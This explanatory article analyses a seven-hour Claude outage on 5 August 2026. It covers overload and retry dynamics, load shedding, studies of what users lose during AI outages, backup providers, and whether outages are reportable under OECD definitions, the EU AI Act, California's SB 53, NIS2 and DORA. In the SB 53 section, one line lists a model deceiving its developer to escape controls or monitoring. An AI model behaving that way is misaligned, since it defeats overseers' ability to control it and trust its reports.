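A loop of timeouts and retries is harder to start at Anthropic because Claude Code waits up to ten minutes by default before timing out, although Anthropic says newer versions resend a request sooner if the API has not begun to reply. When the API returns a 529 error, it also rejects the request instead of adding it to a queue. But Douïeb waited a long time for a capacity message, which suggests that not every refusal on 5 August was quick.

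Lu and colleagues found a loop that doesn't need retries. They ran coding agents on two processors, one to read prompts and one to write answers, and doubled the rate of new tasks for ten minutes. Before the surge, the processor that read prompts was using a twelfth of its capacity. The service did not recover when the arrival rate returned to normal. Over the next hour it completed 17 tasks at an acceptable speed, compared with 138 in a run without the surge, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about a minute.

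The cause was that the extra conversations pushed older ones out of the cache, so the system had to process long prompts again from the beginning. That slowed every task, which kept more conversations open at once and pushed still more out of the cache. To test this explanation, the researchers created another burst and then ended all of its leftover tasks. Service recovered within two minutes. When they let those tasks finish naturally, conversations were still piling up more than an hour after the burst.

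In one of their simulations, a system hit by an especially large surge recovered when new arrivals fell to a fifth of their earlier level, but not when they fell only to two-fifths. Demand for Claude does not normally fall that far during a working morning, so an operator in this position would have to turn people away.

The experiment was small, but this loop is still relevant to Anthropic because Palcuie has described Claude losing its KV cache. Whether a lost cache would lead to a lasting overload depends on how much spare capacity Anthropic has and how quickly it limits new work, and Anthropic has published neither.

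### Refusing requests

Load shedding means refusing some requests so that the servers can finish the rest. Yanacek explains that the aim is to answer the accepted requests before their senders give up, because a later answer is wasted work. In more than 55% of the metastable failures that Huang and colleagues studied, operators reduced load directly.

Refusing a request has to take little processor time. Google's *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the handbook, warns that a server can become overloaded while spending most of its processor time rejecting requests. Shedding can also hide the shortage, because the software that adds servers automatically may never start if shedding keeps the servers' measured load low. The median response time can mislead too, because it looks excellent when a service quickly refuses 60% of its traffic.

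The people who arrive during the surge bear much of the burden. The table gives Zhang and Wang's results for one model under several controls. The last column counts answers that arrived within 14 minutes, including late ones.

| Control | Did service recover within 12 minutes? | Surge requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Limit on retries | Yes | 51–54% |
| Queue capped at 100 requests | Yes | 41% |
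| Newest requests first, with a capped queue | Yes | 93–94% |
| Retries joined to the original request | Yes | 100% |

The capped queue brought service back as early as the researchers' definition of recovery allowed, but it answered fewer of the surge requests than doing nothing. Connecting each retry to the work already under way, instead of starting over, worked best, though nearly half of the surge requests still took more than two minutes. This method also requires a label that identifies each retry as the same request, and OpenAI's software kit did not send one by default when Zhang and Wang tested it.

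### Spacing out and limiting retries

If every program waits the same time before retrying, the retries arrive together. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a test in which 100 agents hit a simulated outage together and all scheduled their next attempt for the same moment. The usual remedy is to lengthen the wait after each failure and add a random amount. Anthropic's software development kit and Claude Code both lengthen the wait after each failure.

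Longer waits between attempts delay the answer for someone whose second attempt would have worked immediately. They also help less in a long outage than in a short one, because they spread attempts out without reducing their number. If each request still leads to four attempts, 95 requests a second will eventually produce 380 attempts a second, whatever the spacing.

Limiting the number of retries avoids this. Google lets a client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. In Google's worst case, this limit means traffic grows to 1.1 times its original level instead of almost three times. In the example above, it would hold attempts to about 105 a second, and the service would recover once engineers had restored the missing servers. However, some requests would fail that another attempt would have saved.

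A provider can only partly enforce such a limit. It can build the limit into its own programs, and its servers can mark an error as not worth retrying, but customers who write their own software can ignore the mark.

### Priorities and usage limits

Google sorts its internal traffic into four classes so that an overloaded service can refuse the least important requests first, such as overnight jobs that can run again hours later. An AI company could put batch work behind live conversations, or free users behind paying ones, as Anthropic did during its long failure of August 2024. Yanacek warns that when services in a large system use conflicting priorities, they can waste work by finishing different parts of different requests.

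Finishing agents' current tasks before accepting new ones makes sense because the conversations for those tasks are already in the cache. Lu and colleagues point out that new tasks may then face a long queue. Their system, BASIN, estimates how much memory each conversation will eventually need and admits new ones only when there is room. In simulations with three to six times the normal traffic, it completed at least 95% of tasks and turned away at most 2.2%. But it has to predict a conversation's length from the first message, and its predictions matched the actual lengths only moderately well.

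Usage limits stop one customer from taking everyone else's capacity. Besides enforcing its ordinary limits, Anthropic may return a 429 error when an organisation's traffic rises very sharply. These limits protect less when many customers are busy at once. In Google's example, the customers' limits add up to more than the service can provide, on the assumption that customers will not all reach them at the same time. If a fault removes servers, demand can exceed the remaining capacity even though every customer stays within their limit. Stricter limits would be safer but would leave expensive chips idle on most days.

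### Moving people to smaller models

People who follow Claude Code's suggestion to switch to a smaller model may be able to keep working while the largest models are at capacity, because a smaller model needs less computing power for each answer. Its answers may be worse, especially on long or difficult tasks.

The move can also spread the overload. In an example from Google, one group of servers fails and its traffic goes to a second group. The second group handles 1,000 requests a second, but at 1,200 it starts to run out of resources and soon completes far fewer than 1,000. Long conversations make this worse, because the new model has none of their earlier text in its cache. In Lu and colleagues' tasks, a full cache reduced the work of reading a prompt by a factor of up to 50, so the first request after a switch could take many times more work than usual.

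Anthropic apparently added Sonnet 5 to its list late. One possible reason is that enough Opus users switched to Sonnet on the morning of 5 August to overload it.

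## What people lose when a model is unavailable: studies of outages

The documented harm from the 5 August outage consists of complaints and interrupted work, like the trouble Fischer reported in Brazil. McNeal mentioned no harm beyond the loss of the service. Companies whose products depend on Claude may have lost money without saying so publicly.

Estimates of what people lose in an outage therefore have to come from other outages, mostly of ChatGPT. Economists like outages because users don't choose when they happen. A researcher can compare what people did during an outage with what they did at the same hour on other days, and attribute the difference to the missing tool. The method works less well when heavy demand caused the outage, because people would have been unusually busy anyway and a comparison with ordinary days understates what they lost.

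### Stock trading

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that trading in American shares fell while ChatGPT was down. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, the researchers used eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, and searched the news to make sure that no other service had failed at the same times. Trading volume fell only about half an hour into an outage, which means few investors can have been using ChatGPT to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news, and for those whose owners included many institutions that trade often. Both patterns fit investors using ChatGPT to digest announcements.

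The size of the effect is less clear, and two articles from the researchers' own university give different figures. Chong puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at roughly 6%. Both figures seem large for 2023. If investors who lost ChatGPT halved their trading, they would have to account for 12% to 20% of all trading to produce such a fall. There were only eight outages, so a few quiet afternoons could have inflated the estimate.

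*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found an effect in the same direction using a larger sample, 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. Measured in five-minute intervals, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages and their number of trades by 6.3%. The result holds when days with company news or major economic announcements are left out, and a placebo test found no effect. But the standard errors imply that the true fall in volume could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

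Prices also seem to adjust to news more slowly during outages, according to *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*. This harms the market as a whole, including people who have never used a chatbot.

On 5 August, Anthropic announced its fix at 13:08 UTC, 22 minutes before the New York Stock Exchange opened, and only the shorter Opus 5 incident overlapped with trading there. Any effect on trading would have to show up in European markets, which were open for most of the outage.

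### Programming

The most relevant study for Claude's users is about people who write trading bots. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and internet companies, including 727 at Anthropic, and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Bots on Ethereum make money by, for example, buying a currency in one market and selling it in another within the same transaction. Each bot trades through a contract, a small program stored on the blockchain, so the blockchain records when someone releases new trading code and when existing code trades.

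Wu estimated how many bot operators released new trading code after an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, relative to the normal number.

| Day | Operators releasing code (normal = 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |

Over the four days combined, releases were about 15% lower, with an interval from 31% to almost zero. Wu attributes the second dip to a pipeline delay, in which an outage that interrupts final testing holds up that day's release, while one that interrupts writing holds up a release planned for two days later. Bots already running kept trading at their normal rate, because they have to act in milliseconds and cannot wait for a language model. The same operators also released other kinds of contract about as often as usual,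 so a general disturbance is an unlikely explanation.

Wu assumes that the effect compounds with each hour, so an outage of *H* hours multiplies releases by 0.67^(*H*/8). The outage of 5 August lasted 7 hours and 8 minutes, which gives a factor of 0.70, or 30% fewer operators releasing code that day. For the average Anthropic disruption in the sample, which lasted 2.8 hours, the drop is 13%. These figures are averages over outages of every severity, so the real effect on 5 August was probably smaller if most requests succeeded.

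The result calls for caution. Operators released only about four new trading contracts a day, so a fall of a third is little more than one contract a day. In Wu's hourly analysis, releases fell to 0.68 of normal during OpenAI's outages, but across all 17 AI companies they were 0.96 of normal, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.38, which is no detectable effect. The blockchain also does not record who uses Claude or any other AI tool.

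A longer interruption had a different effect. Italy banned ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, and *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI* compares 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. In the days after the ban, less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code. Experienced programmers were mostly unaffected, apart from small effects on routine tasks. The likely explanation is that beginners had been spending time on wrong answers without being able to recognise them.

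*Beyond Code* (2025) studies the same ban among 88,022 developers and finds more favourable results, with access to ChatGPT raising productivity by 6.4% and knowledge sharing by 9.6%. It looks beyond the first days after the ban, which may explain part of the difference. Because Italians could get around the ban or use other tools, both studies may understate the effect of losing access completely. Neither is a good guide to August 2026, when many programmers were handing whole tasks to an agent instead of pasting questions into a chat window.

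The ban affected financial analysts too. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

### Students, call centres and offices

Losing access to a model can also help people. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports a study of 113 students on two programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. The study used ChatGPT outages to test whether students who copied answers from ChatGPT learned less. If ChatGPT failed while a student was working on a question, that student copied less through no choice of their own. This avoided a problem with simply comparing students by how much they copied, which is that those who copy a lot may be weaker or busier to begin with.

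Each fully copied answer lowered the grades on later questions by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. If so, an outage during homework would have helped the student, at least by the end of the course.

However, the estimate is fragile. The researchers could not see who used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each of 6,594 answers resembled the nearest of 50 answers that ChatGPT gave to the same question. Outages predicted accumulated copying only weakly, with an F-statistic of 5.6, where economists usually want at least 10. Taken literally, the estimate implies that ten copied answers lower a student's result by 0.6 of a grade, which is hard to believe in a group whose average was 0.95. In two laboratory experiments, Lehmann and colleagues found no significant effect of access to a model on learning overall.

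In customer service, some of the benefit of an AI assistant seems to last through an outage. Wu cites a 2025 study by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which support agents who had used an assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, which is easier than learning from an assistant that writes a whole program for its user.

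Studies with large samples show little of what people do while a model is unavailable. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to work without language models for four days and write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. The participants put tasks off, accepted rougher writing and underestimated how long things would take. One described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Some asked colleagues for help, which they had been avoiding for fear of being a nuisance, and two found that help more useful than the model. Several felt that the work was more their own.

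The participants had volunteered and knew in advance that they would be without a model, so the study is a poor substitute for an outage. It may also understate the harm, because people could decline to take part at a bad time, which they can't do in a real outage. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

### What an outage can and cannot measure

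Suppose that a share *s* of a group would have used the model during an outage, and that without it they get a fraction *e* less done. A researcher who observes the whole group sees a fall of

*s* × *e*.

A 6% fall in output could mean that 12% of people lost half their output, or that 60% lost a tenth of theirs. To tell which happened, researchers need to know who uses the tool, and most of these studies lack that information.

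The result also applies only to effects over a few hours or days on people who already rely on the model. They have arranged their work around it, so losing it suddenly may hurt them more than losing it with time to adapt. The rebound on the third day in Wu's data suggests that some of the loss is only a delay. Outages provide almost no evidence about people who don't use AI, or about skills that fade over years of use. Even if every programmer stopped work during an outage, that wouldn't show they had forgotten how to program, because they might just prefer to wait until it ended.

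### How much programmers depend on these tools

By 2026 programmers had much more to lose from an outage than in 2023. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found that autonomous coding agents and earlier AI tools together raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%.

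If a programmer immediately returned to their pace from before they used the agent when it failed, commits would fall by 64% and releases by 23%. The fall in releases is probably closer to what an employer would notice. Both figures are rough. The loss would be smaller for people who switched to another tool or caught up later, and larger for any who had taken on projects they may not be able to manage alone.

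Demirer and colleagues did not study Claude separately. Anthropic's revenue suggests that many firms pay for Claude, but a firm that spends heavily on a tool may still be able to work without it for a morning.

Users' accounts of an outage are anecdotes, and the people who post them are seldom typical. During the failure of 24 August, Outage.Report showed one post from someone in the middle of "extremely important research" and another from someone joking that "devs are finally going to get a good night sleep!!" *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a study of online reactions to a ChatGPT outage in 2024, describes a similar mixture of frustration, anxiety and humour.

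### Whether a second provider solves the problem

The usual advice after an outage is to keep an account with a second AI company. On paper it works extremely well. A service that fails 0.6% of the time, roughly what Anthropic reported for claude.ai in August, is down for 13 hours in 90 days. If a second service fails equally often and independently, the share of time when both are down is

0.006 × 0.006 = 0.000036,

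or about five minutes in 90 days.

That result depends a lot on what counts as failing. Wu counts the hours in which a company had an open incident that affected developers and lasted between one hour and a day. From January 2025 to October 2026, these hours made up about 5% of the time at Anthropic and slightly more at OpenAI. At those rates, again assuming independence, both companies would have an open incident at the same time for about six hours in 90 days. Many requests succeed during such incidents, so six hours is too pessimistic. Still, the five-minute figure is too low for anyone whose work suffers when a service is unreliable but not completely down.

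It is also doubtful that the services fail independently, because AI companies rent from some of the same suppliers. Oh and colleagues mention that a failure in November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. In Wu's registry, cloud suppliers caused 27% of the outages at AI companies that have a stated cause. The true share could be quite different, since 95% of the companies' reports give no cause. Two AI companies may also use different parts of the same cloud, so a fault at their supplier may not stop both. But even a little overlap matters, and the table shows the effect if a tenth of each service's downtime comes from faults that stop both.

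| Arrangement | Time without service in 90 days |
|---|---|
| One provider | 13 hours |
| Two, failing independently | 5 minutes |
| Two, with a tenth of downtime in common | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Two, failing independently, but the second can do only 70% of the work | Equivalent to 3.9 hours |

Simultaneous outages at several AI companies are common enough for researchers to study them. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that treats them as a separate category in its data on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

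One company's outage can also cause another's. Suppose two services have equal traffic and each runs at 80% of capacity. If one fails and a quarter of its users move to the other, the second reaches full capacity. If half of them move, it receives 120% of its capacity and has to refuse one request in six. No such chain reaction was reported on 5 August, when the only known trouble was at Anthropic, and a customer with a working alternative would probably have been fine.

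Some failures happen outside the AI companies. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* reports that several GitHub services were inaccessible for more than seven hours because a component in one data centre could not handle record traffic. Monthly commits had risen from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. A programmer who keeps code on GitHub may be stuck during such an outage even when AI models are available.

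The last row of the table is probably the most important in practice. Someone who asks a chatbot questions can switch to a rival in a minute, but a company that has spent months adjusting prompts, tools and tests to Claude may find that another model misreads its instructions or formats answers in a way that breaks its software. Switching models halfway through an agent's long task also requires transferring the conversation and unfinished work. If the second model can take over only 70% of the work, the other 30% still stops for 13 hours, and a more reliable second provider would hardly help.

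Cheng told Lee that fears that one AI tool's outage could shut down the market were "unwarranted", because large institutions use several tools. That may be true of banks, but Wu's daily results suggest that smaller operators are less well prepared. Their releases fell when Anthropic or OpenAI had trouble, even though other companies' models were usually available.

A backup is therefore of little use until someone has run real work on it. For many firms, an easier first step is a second Claude model, such as Haiku 4.5 on 5 August, or the same model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because either needs fewer changes to prompts. Neither would help if the fault were in something all the versions share.

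## Whether an outage counts as an AI incident in databases, laws and contracts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public database of harm involving AI, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It includes the Claude failure of 27 July 2026, which lasted about an hour. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* mentions more than 2,000 outage reports. It classes the failure as an AI incident because it disrupted a service, but as a "limited" one because the service was commercial rather than critical infrastructure and nobody had reported an injury or a violation of rights.

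The OECD monitor's entry for 5 August, *Global Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026), again uses the label "AI incident". It files the harm under "Economic/Property", although according to its explanation no specific harm was reported.

The summary in that entry dates the outage to 5 June, which is probably a mistake for 5 August. The entry is dated 5 August and describes Anthropic as still monitoring the recovery after a fix, which fits that afternoon. VPN Central's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* reports that Claude also failed on 5 June, from 15:08 to 18:27 UTC.

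### How the monitor chooses its labels

Language models write the entries in the OECD's incident monitor and choose their labels. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that starts from a news service covering more than 150,000 articles a day. A small OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The larger model then classifies each article separately, and the most common answer decides the event's label. The OECD does not verify the articles, and each entry carries a notice that the entry does not represent the OECD's official views.

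The entry for 5 August is therefore evidence of how a language model read the press coverage, and other entries show that such readings can be inconsistent. In the OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), from 25 July, the explanation begins with the conclusion that the outage is neither an incident nor a hazard because it caused no harm. That conclusion is then reversed, and the explanation ends by repeating dozens of times that the event is an incident only if the outage caused harm, but the entry still went into the monitor.

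The threshold for inclusion is low. The OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) covers a failure on 19 July that drew just over 250 complaints.

The AI Incident Database, a separate project with human editors, is more selective than the OECD's monitor. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new incidents from May to July 2026. The OECD's monitor adds at least ten incidents or hazards a day, or roughly 900 in the same period. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that one of that database's classification schemes lists financial loss as a harm, so an outage could still qualify for inclusion if someone documented such a loss.

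### The OECD's definitions

The monitor's labels are supposed to follow definitions that Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew up with a group of experts. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
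- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not done so. Near misses are hazards.

The outage of 5 August was a malfunction in any ordinary sense, but it is harder to say whether it led to harm. The monitor's explanations treat the disruption of the service as the harm. The OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026), about a failure on 23 June, does so explicitly. But the list of harms includes disruption only when it affects critical infrastructure. If losing the service were harm in itself, every AI malfunction that users noticed would be an incident, and the list would have no purpose.

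Perset and Aranda count financial losses as harm to property and set no minimum. Some company that depended on Claude almost certainly lost money on 5 August, so on that reading the outage was an AI incident. If nobody lost anything, it was a hazard. The monitor's label is therefore probably right, though for the wrong reason. The label reveals little about how severe the outage was, because one freelancer losing a morning's work would be enough for it to apply.

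Perset and Aranda have a separate category for serious incidents, which are those that cause a death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a serious breach of rights, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. No known effect of the 5 August outage comes close to any of these.

### Which reporting laws applied

Being listed in an incident database has no legal consequences. A company has to report a failure only if a law requires it, and AI laws define incidents much more narrowly than the databases do.

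| Law | Status on 5 August 2026 | What must be reported |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55: the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | "Serious incidents" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk AI systems | No practical effect before December 2027 | "Serious incidents" |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not in force until January 2027 | "Critical safety incidents" |

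The part of the EU's law that matters most for Anthropic is Article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This broadly means models so capable and so widely used that their failures could affect the whole EU market. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The Commission could not enforce this duty until 2 August 2026, three days before the outage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

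The European Commission's *Article 73* gives providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days if it disrupted critical infrastructure. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start to apply in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so Article 73 covers hardly any systems until then.

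### "Serious incident" in the EU

Both articles rely on the same definition. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
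- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to read these words. It is a draft and does not cover general-purpose models, but it is still useful because the definition is the same. It lists "temporary system downtime" as an example of an incident or malfunction, so an outage meets the first half of the definition.

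The outage would then have to cause one of the four results, and the clause on critical infrastructure seems the closest fit. Suppose that an electricity company used Opus 5 to plan repairs and fell badly behind on 5 August. The disruption might well be serious, since the draft's examples include "disruption in social and economic activities". It would also have to be irreversible. The draft suggests looking for signs such as destroyed equipment that is hard to replace, contaminated water, or essential records that nobody can restore. If the company resumed normal work when Claude came back, the disruption would not meet this condition, however long the outage lasted.

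Lost income probably wouldn't count as serious harm to property either, because the draft describes physical damage. The property must be so badly damaged that it can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The OECD's definition is much broader on this point, since it includes any financial loss.

An outage could still be reportable if it led to a death. The draft counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, so a few minutes of downtime could qualify if a hospital depended on the system at the time. Nobody has reported such a case from the 5 August outage.

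The law is also unclear about what has to malfunction. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* identifies a contradiction over whether the rules concern AI systems or the models inside them. The distinction matters for an outage because a model can be working properly while the servers that run it are failing.

Anthropic has signed the EU's voluntary code for meeting these duties, according to *Frontier AI Regulations*, a guide by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The root-cause analysis has to describe the model outputs that led to the incident, which is possible when a model gave dangerous advice but not when an outage stopped it from producing any outputs.

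The code also requires reports to give the start and end dates of the incident, the harm, and the chain of events that led to it. If the outage had qualified, Anthropic would have had to give the AI Office much of the information missing from its public log. The public might still not have seen it, because Article 55 makes such reports confidential.

### "Critical safety incident" in California and New York

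California's law is even further from covering outages. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits critical safety incidents to four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this causes "death or bodily injury"
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
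- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Amendments to the bill narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

The catastrophic risk in the second situation can involve more than $1 billion in damage, but the damage has to come about in particular ways. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* lists these as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crimes that a model commits autonomously, and loss of control. An outage that cost Claude's customers $2 billion would not be a critical safety incident unless one of these had caused the loss.

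A developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that members of the public can also submit reports. The California Legislature's text and a section of the law reproduced on a legal website both show that developers' reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records act. A report could therefore exist without being published, but Anthropic had no apparent reason to file one for this outage.

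New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force at the time of the outage. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, described the bill before it was signed as similar to the final version of SB 53. If the two laws also define critical safety incidents similarly, an outage like that of 5 August would not have to be reported under the RAISE Act in 2027 either.

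None of these laws sets a reporting threshold based on how long a service fails, how many requests fail or how many people lose access. So seven hours of errors would not trigger a report, and even seven days would not do so automatically.

### Rules on operational resilience

Other laws do treat lost service as a problem in itself, but the duty to report it falls mainly on organisations that society depends on. The EU's NIS2 directive on network and information security covers sectors such as energy, transport and health. Its definition of an incident includes events that compromise the "availability" of data or services. Organisations in those sectors must report an incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption to their operations.

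The electricity company in the earlier example might therefore have had to report the disruption that morning. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, if an AI system caused a disruption that a company reported under NIS2, the system's provider should also treat it as a serious incident under the AI Act, but only if the disruption was irreversible. So a customer may have to report an outage when the AI company does not.

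The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to report major failures of their computer systems, including failures that start with a supplier. One threshold for a major failure is more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical or important function. The outage of 5 August could have met that threshold at a bank that ran such a function on one of the four models. It would generally have had to meet a second threshold too, such as the number of clients affected, before the bank was required to report it.

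DORA also allows European supervisors to designate critical technology suppliers and oversee them directly. Their first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI. In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers count as critical third parties to the financial system. It had designated none by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers.

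A bank that buys Claude through a cloud company on the European list has a supplier under direct supervision. Anthropic was not on the 2025 list, so this did not apply to banks that bought the model directly from it.

### What Anthropic promised its customers

For most people affected on 5 August, the only rules about availability were in their contracts with Anthropic. The consumer terms in use in 2025 offered Claude "as is" and "as available", and the business terms did not promise uninterrupted service. Anthropic's Priority Tier, for API customers who committed to paying for capacity in advance, had a target of 99.5% uptime. Large customers can negotiate their own agreements, which are usually private.

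Whether a seven-hour outage misses a 99.5% uptime target depends on how the contract measures downtime. August has 744 hours, so a monthly target of 99.5% allows 3.7 hours of downtime. The table compares the main incident with that allowance, assuming nothing else failed that month.

| How downtime is measured | Downtime on 5 August | Target missed? |
|---|---|---|
| All the time an incident is open | 7.1 hours | Yes |
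| Statuspage's weights, if a partial outage | 2.1 hours | No |
| Statuspage's weights, if degraded performance | None | No |
| Share of requests that fail | 7.1 hours × the share | Only if more than about 52% failed |

A customer would need their own records of failed requests to make a claim on the last basis.

Anthropic didn't mention credits or refunds in any of its six notes that day. Credits in proportion to the time lost would have been tiny anyway, because seven hours is about 1% of a month, or 19 cents on a $20 subscription. A programmer who lost a morning's work lost far more than that, and for a business the gap could be thousands of times larger. Credits give a provider some reason to avoid outages, but they cover very little of what customers lose.

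### An ordinary fault or a safety matter

A major argument for treating an outage as an ordinary IT fault is that the model does nothing during one, so it gives no dangerous advice and escapes no controls. Email and payment systems also fail, and the remedies are the same: spare capacity, backups and better contracts. VPN Central similarly advises security teams to keep availability failures separate from security incidents, because an outage does not in itself mean that data has leaked.

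Reports also take time to write and read. The European Commission defends the narrow scope of Article 73 by arguing that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that need no action. A regulator that received reports of all 26 of Anthropic's August incidents, and of similar incidents at every other AI company, could easily miss the report of a model that had helped someone make a weapon.

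The opposing argument is that a popular model's failure can stop thousands of products at once, whereas the failure of one company's email server stops only that company. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) records a day in September when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had trouble, and calls the disrupted service "critical". That word is weak evidence because it comes from a language model's summary, but the event is still a problem for anyone whose backup plan is another chatbot.

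The EU's definition of systemic risk partly reflects this concern. It refers to a model's "reach" and to effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which describes a large outage quite well. But the risk must also be specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, whereas any online service can go down. Supporters of wider reporting could argue that people depend on these models because they are so capable. That is fair, but it stretches the definition's wording, and the serious-incident test would still require one of the four kinds of harm.

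The disagreement is partly about what people use the models for. An outage is a nuisance to someone drafting an email with Claude, but it leaves a hospital less protected if Claude is monitoring its network for attacks. The same server failure could cause both, and Anthropic may not know which customers rely on Claude for critical work. That favours the approach of NIS2 and DORA, which start from the function that was interrupted.

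Those laws also have a gap, because each customer sees only its own part of an outage. If forty hospitals and banks each lost a minor function on the same morning, none might have anything to report, and no authority would learn that they had all depended on one model. Perset and Aranda allow for small incidents adding up to a serious one, but someone has to collect the small ones first. A short report from the AI company on any long outage, giving the error rate, the cause and the number of business customers affected, would fill most of this gap and take little work. An outage would not have to be a catastrophe to be reported, and a threshold of several hours would exclude routine faults.
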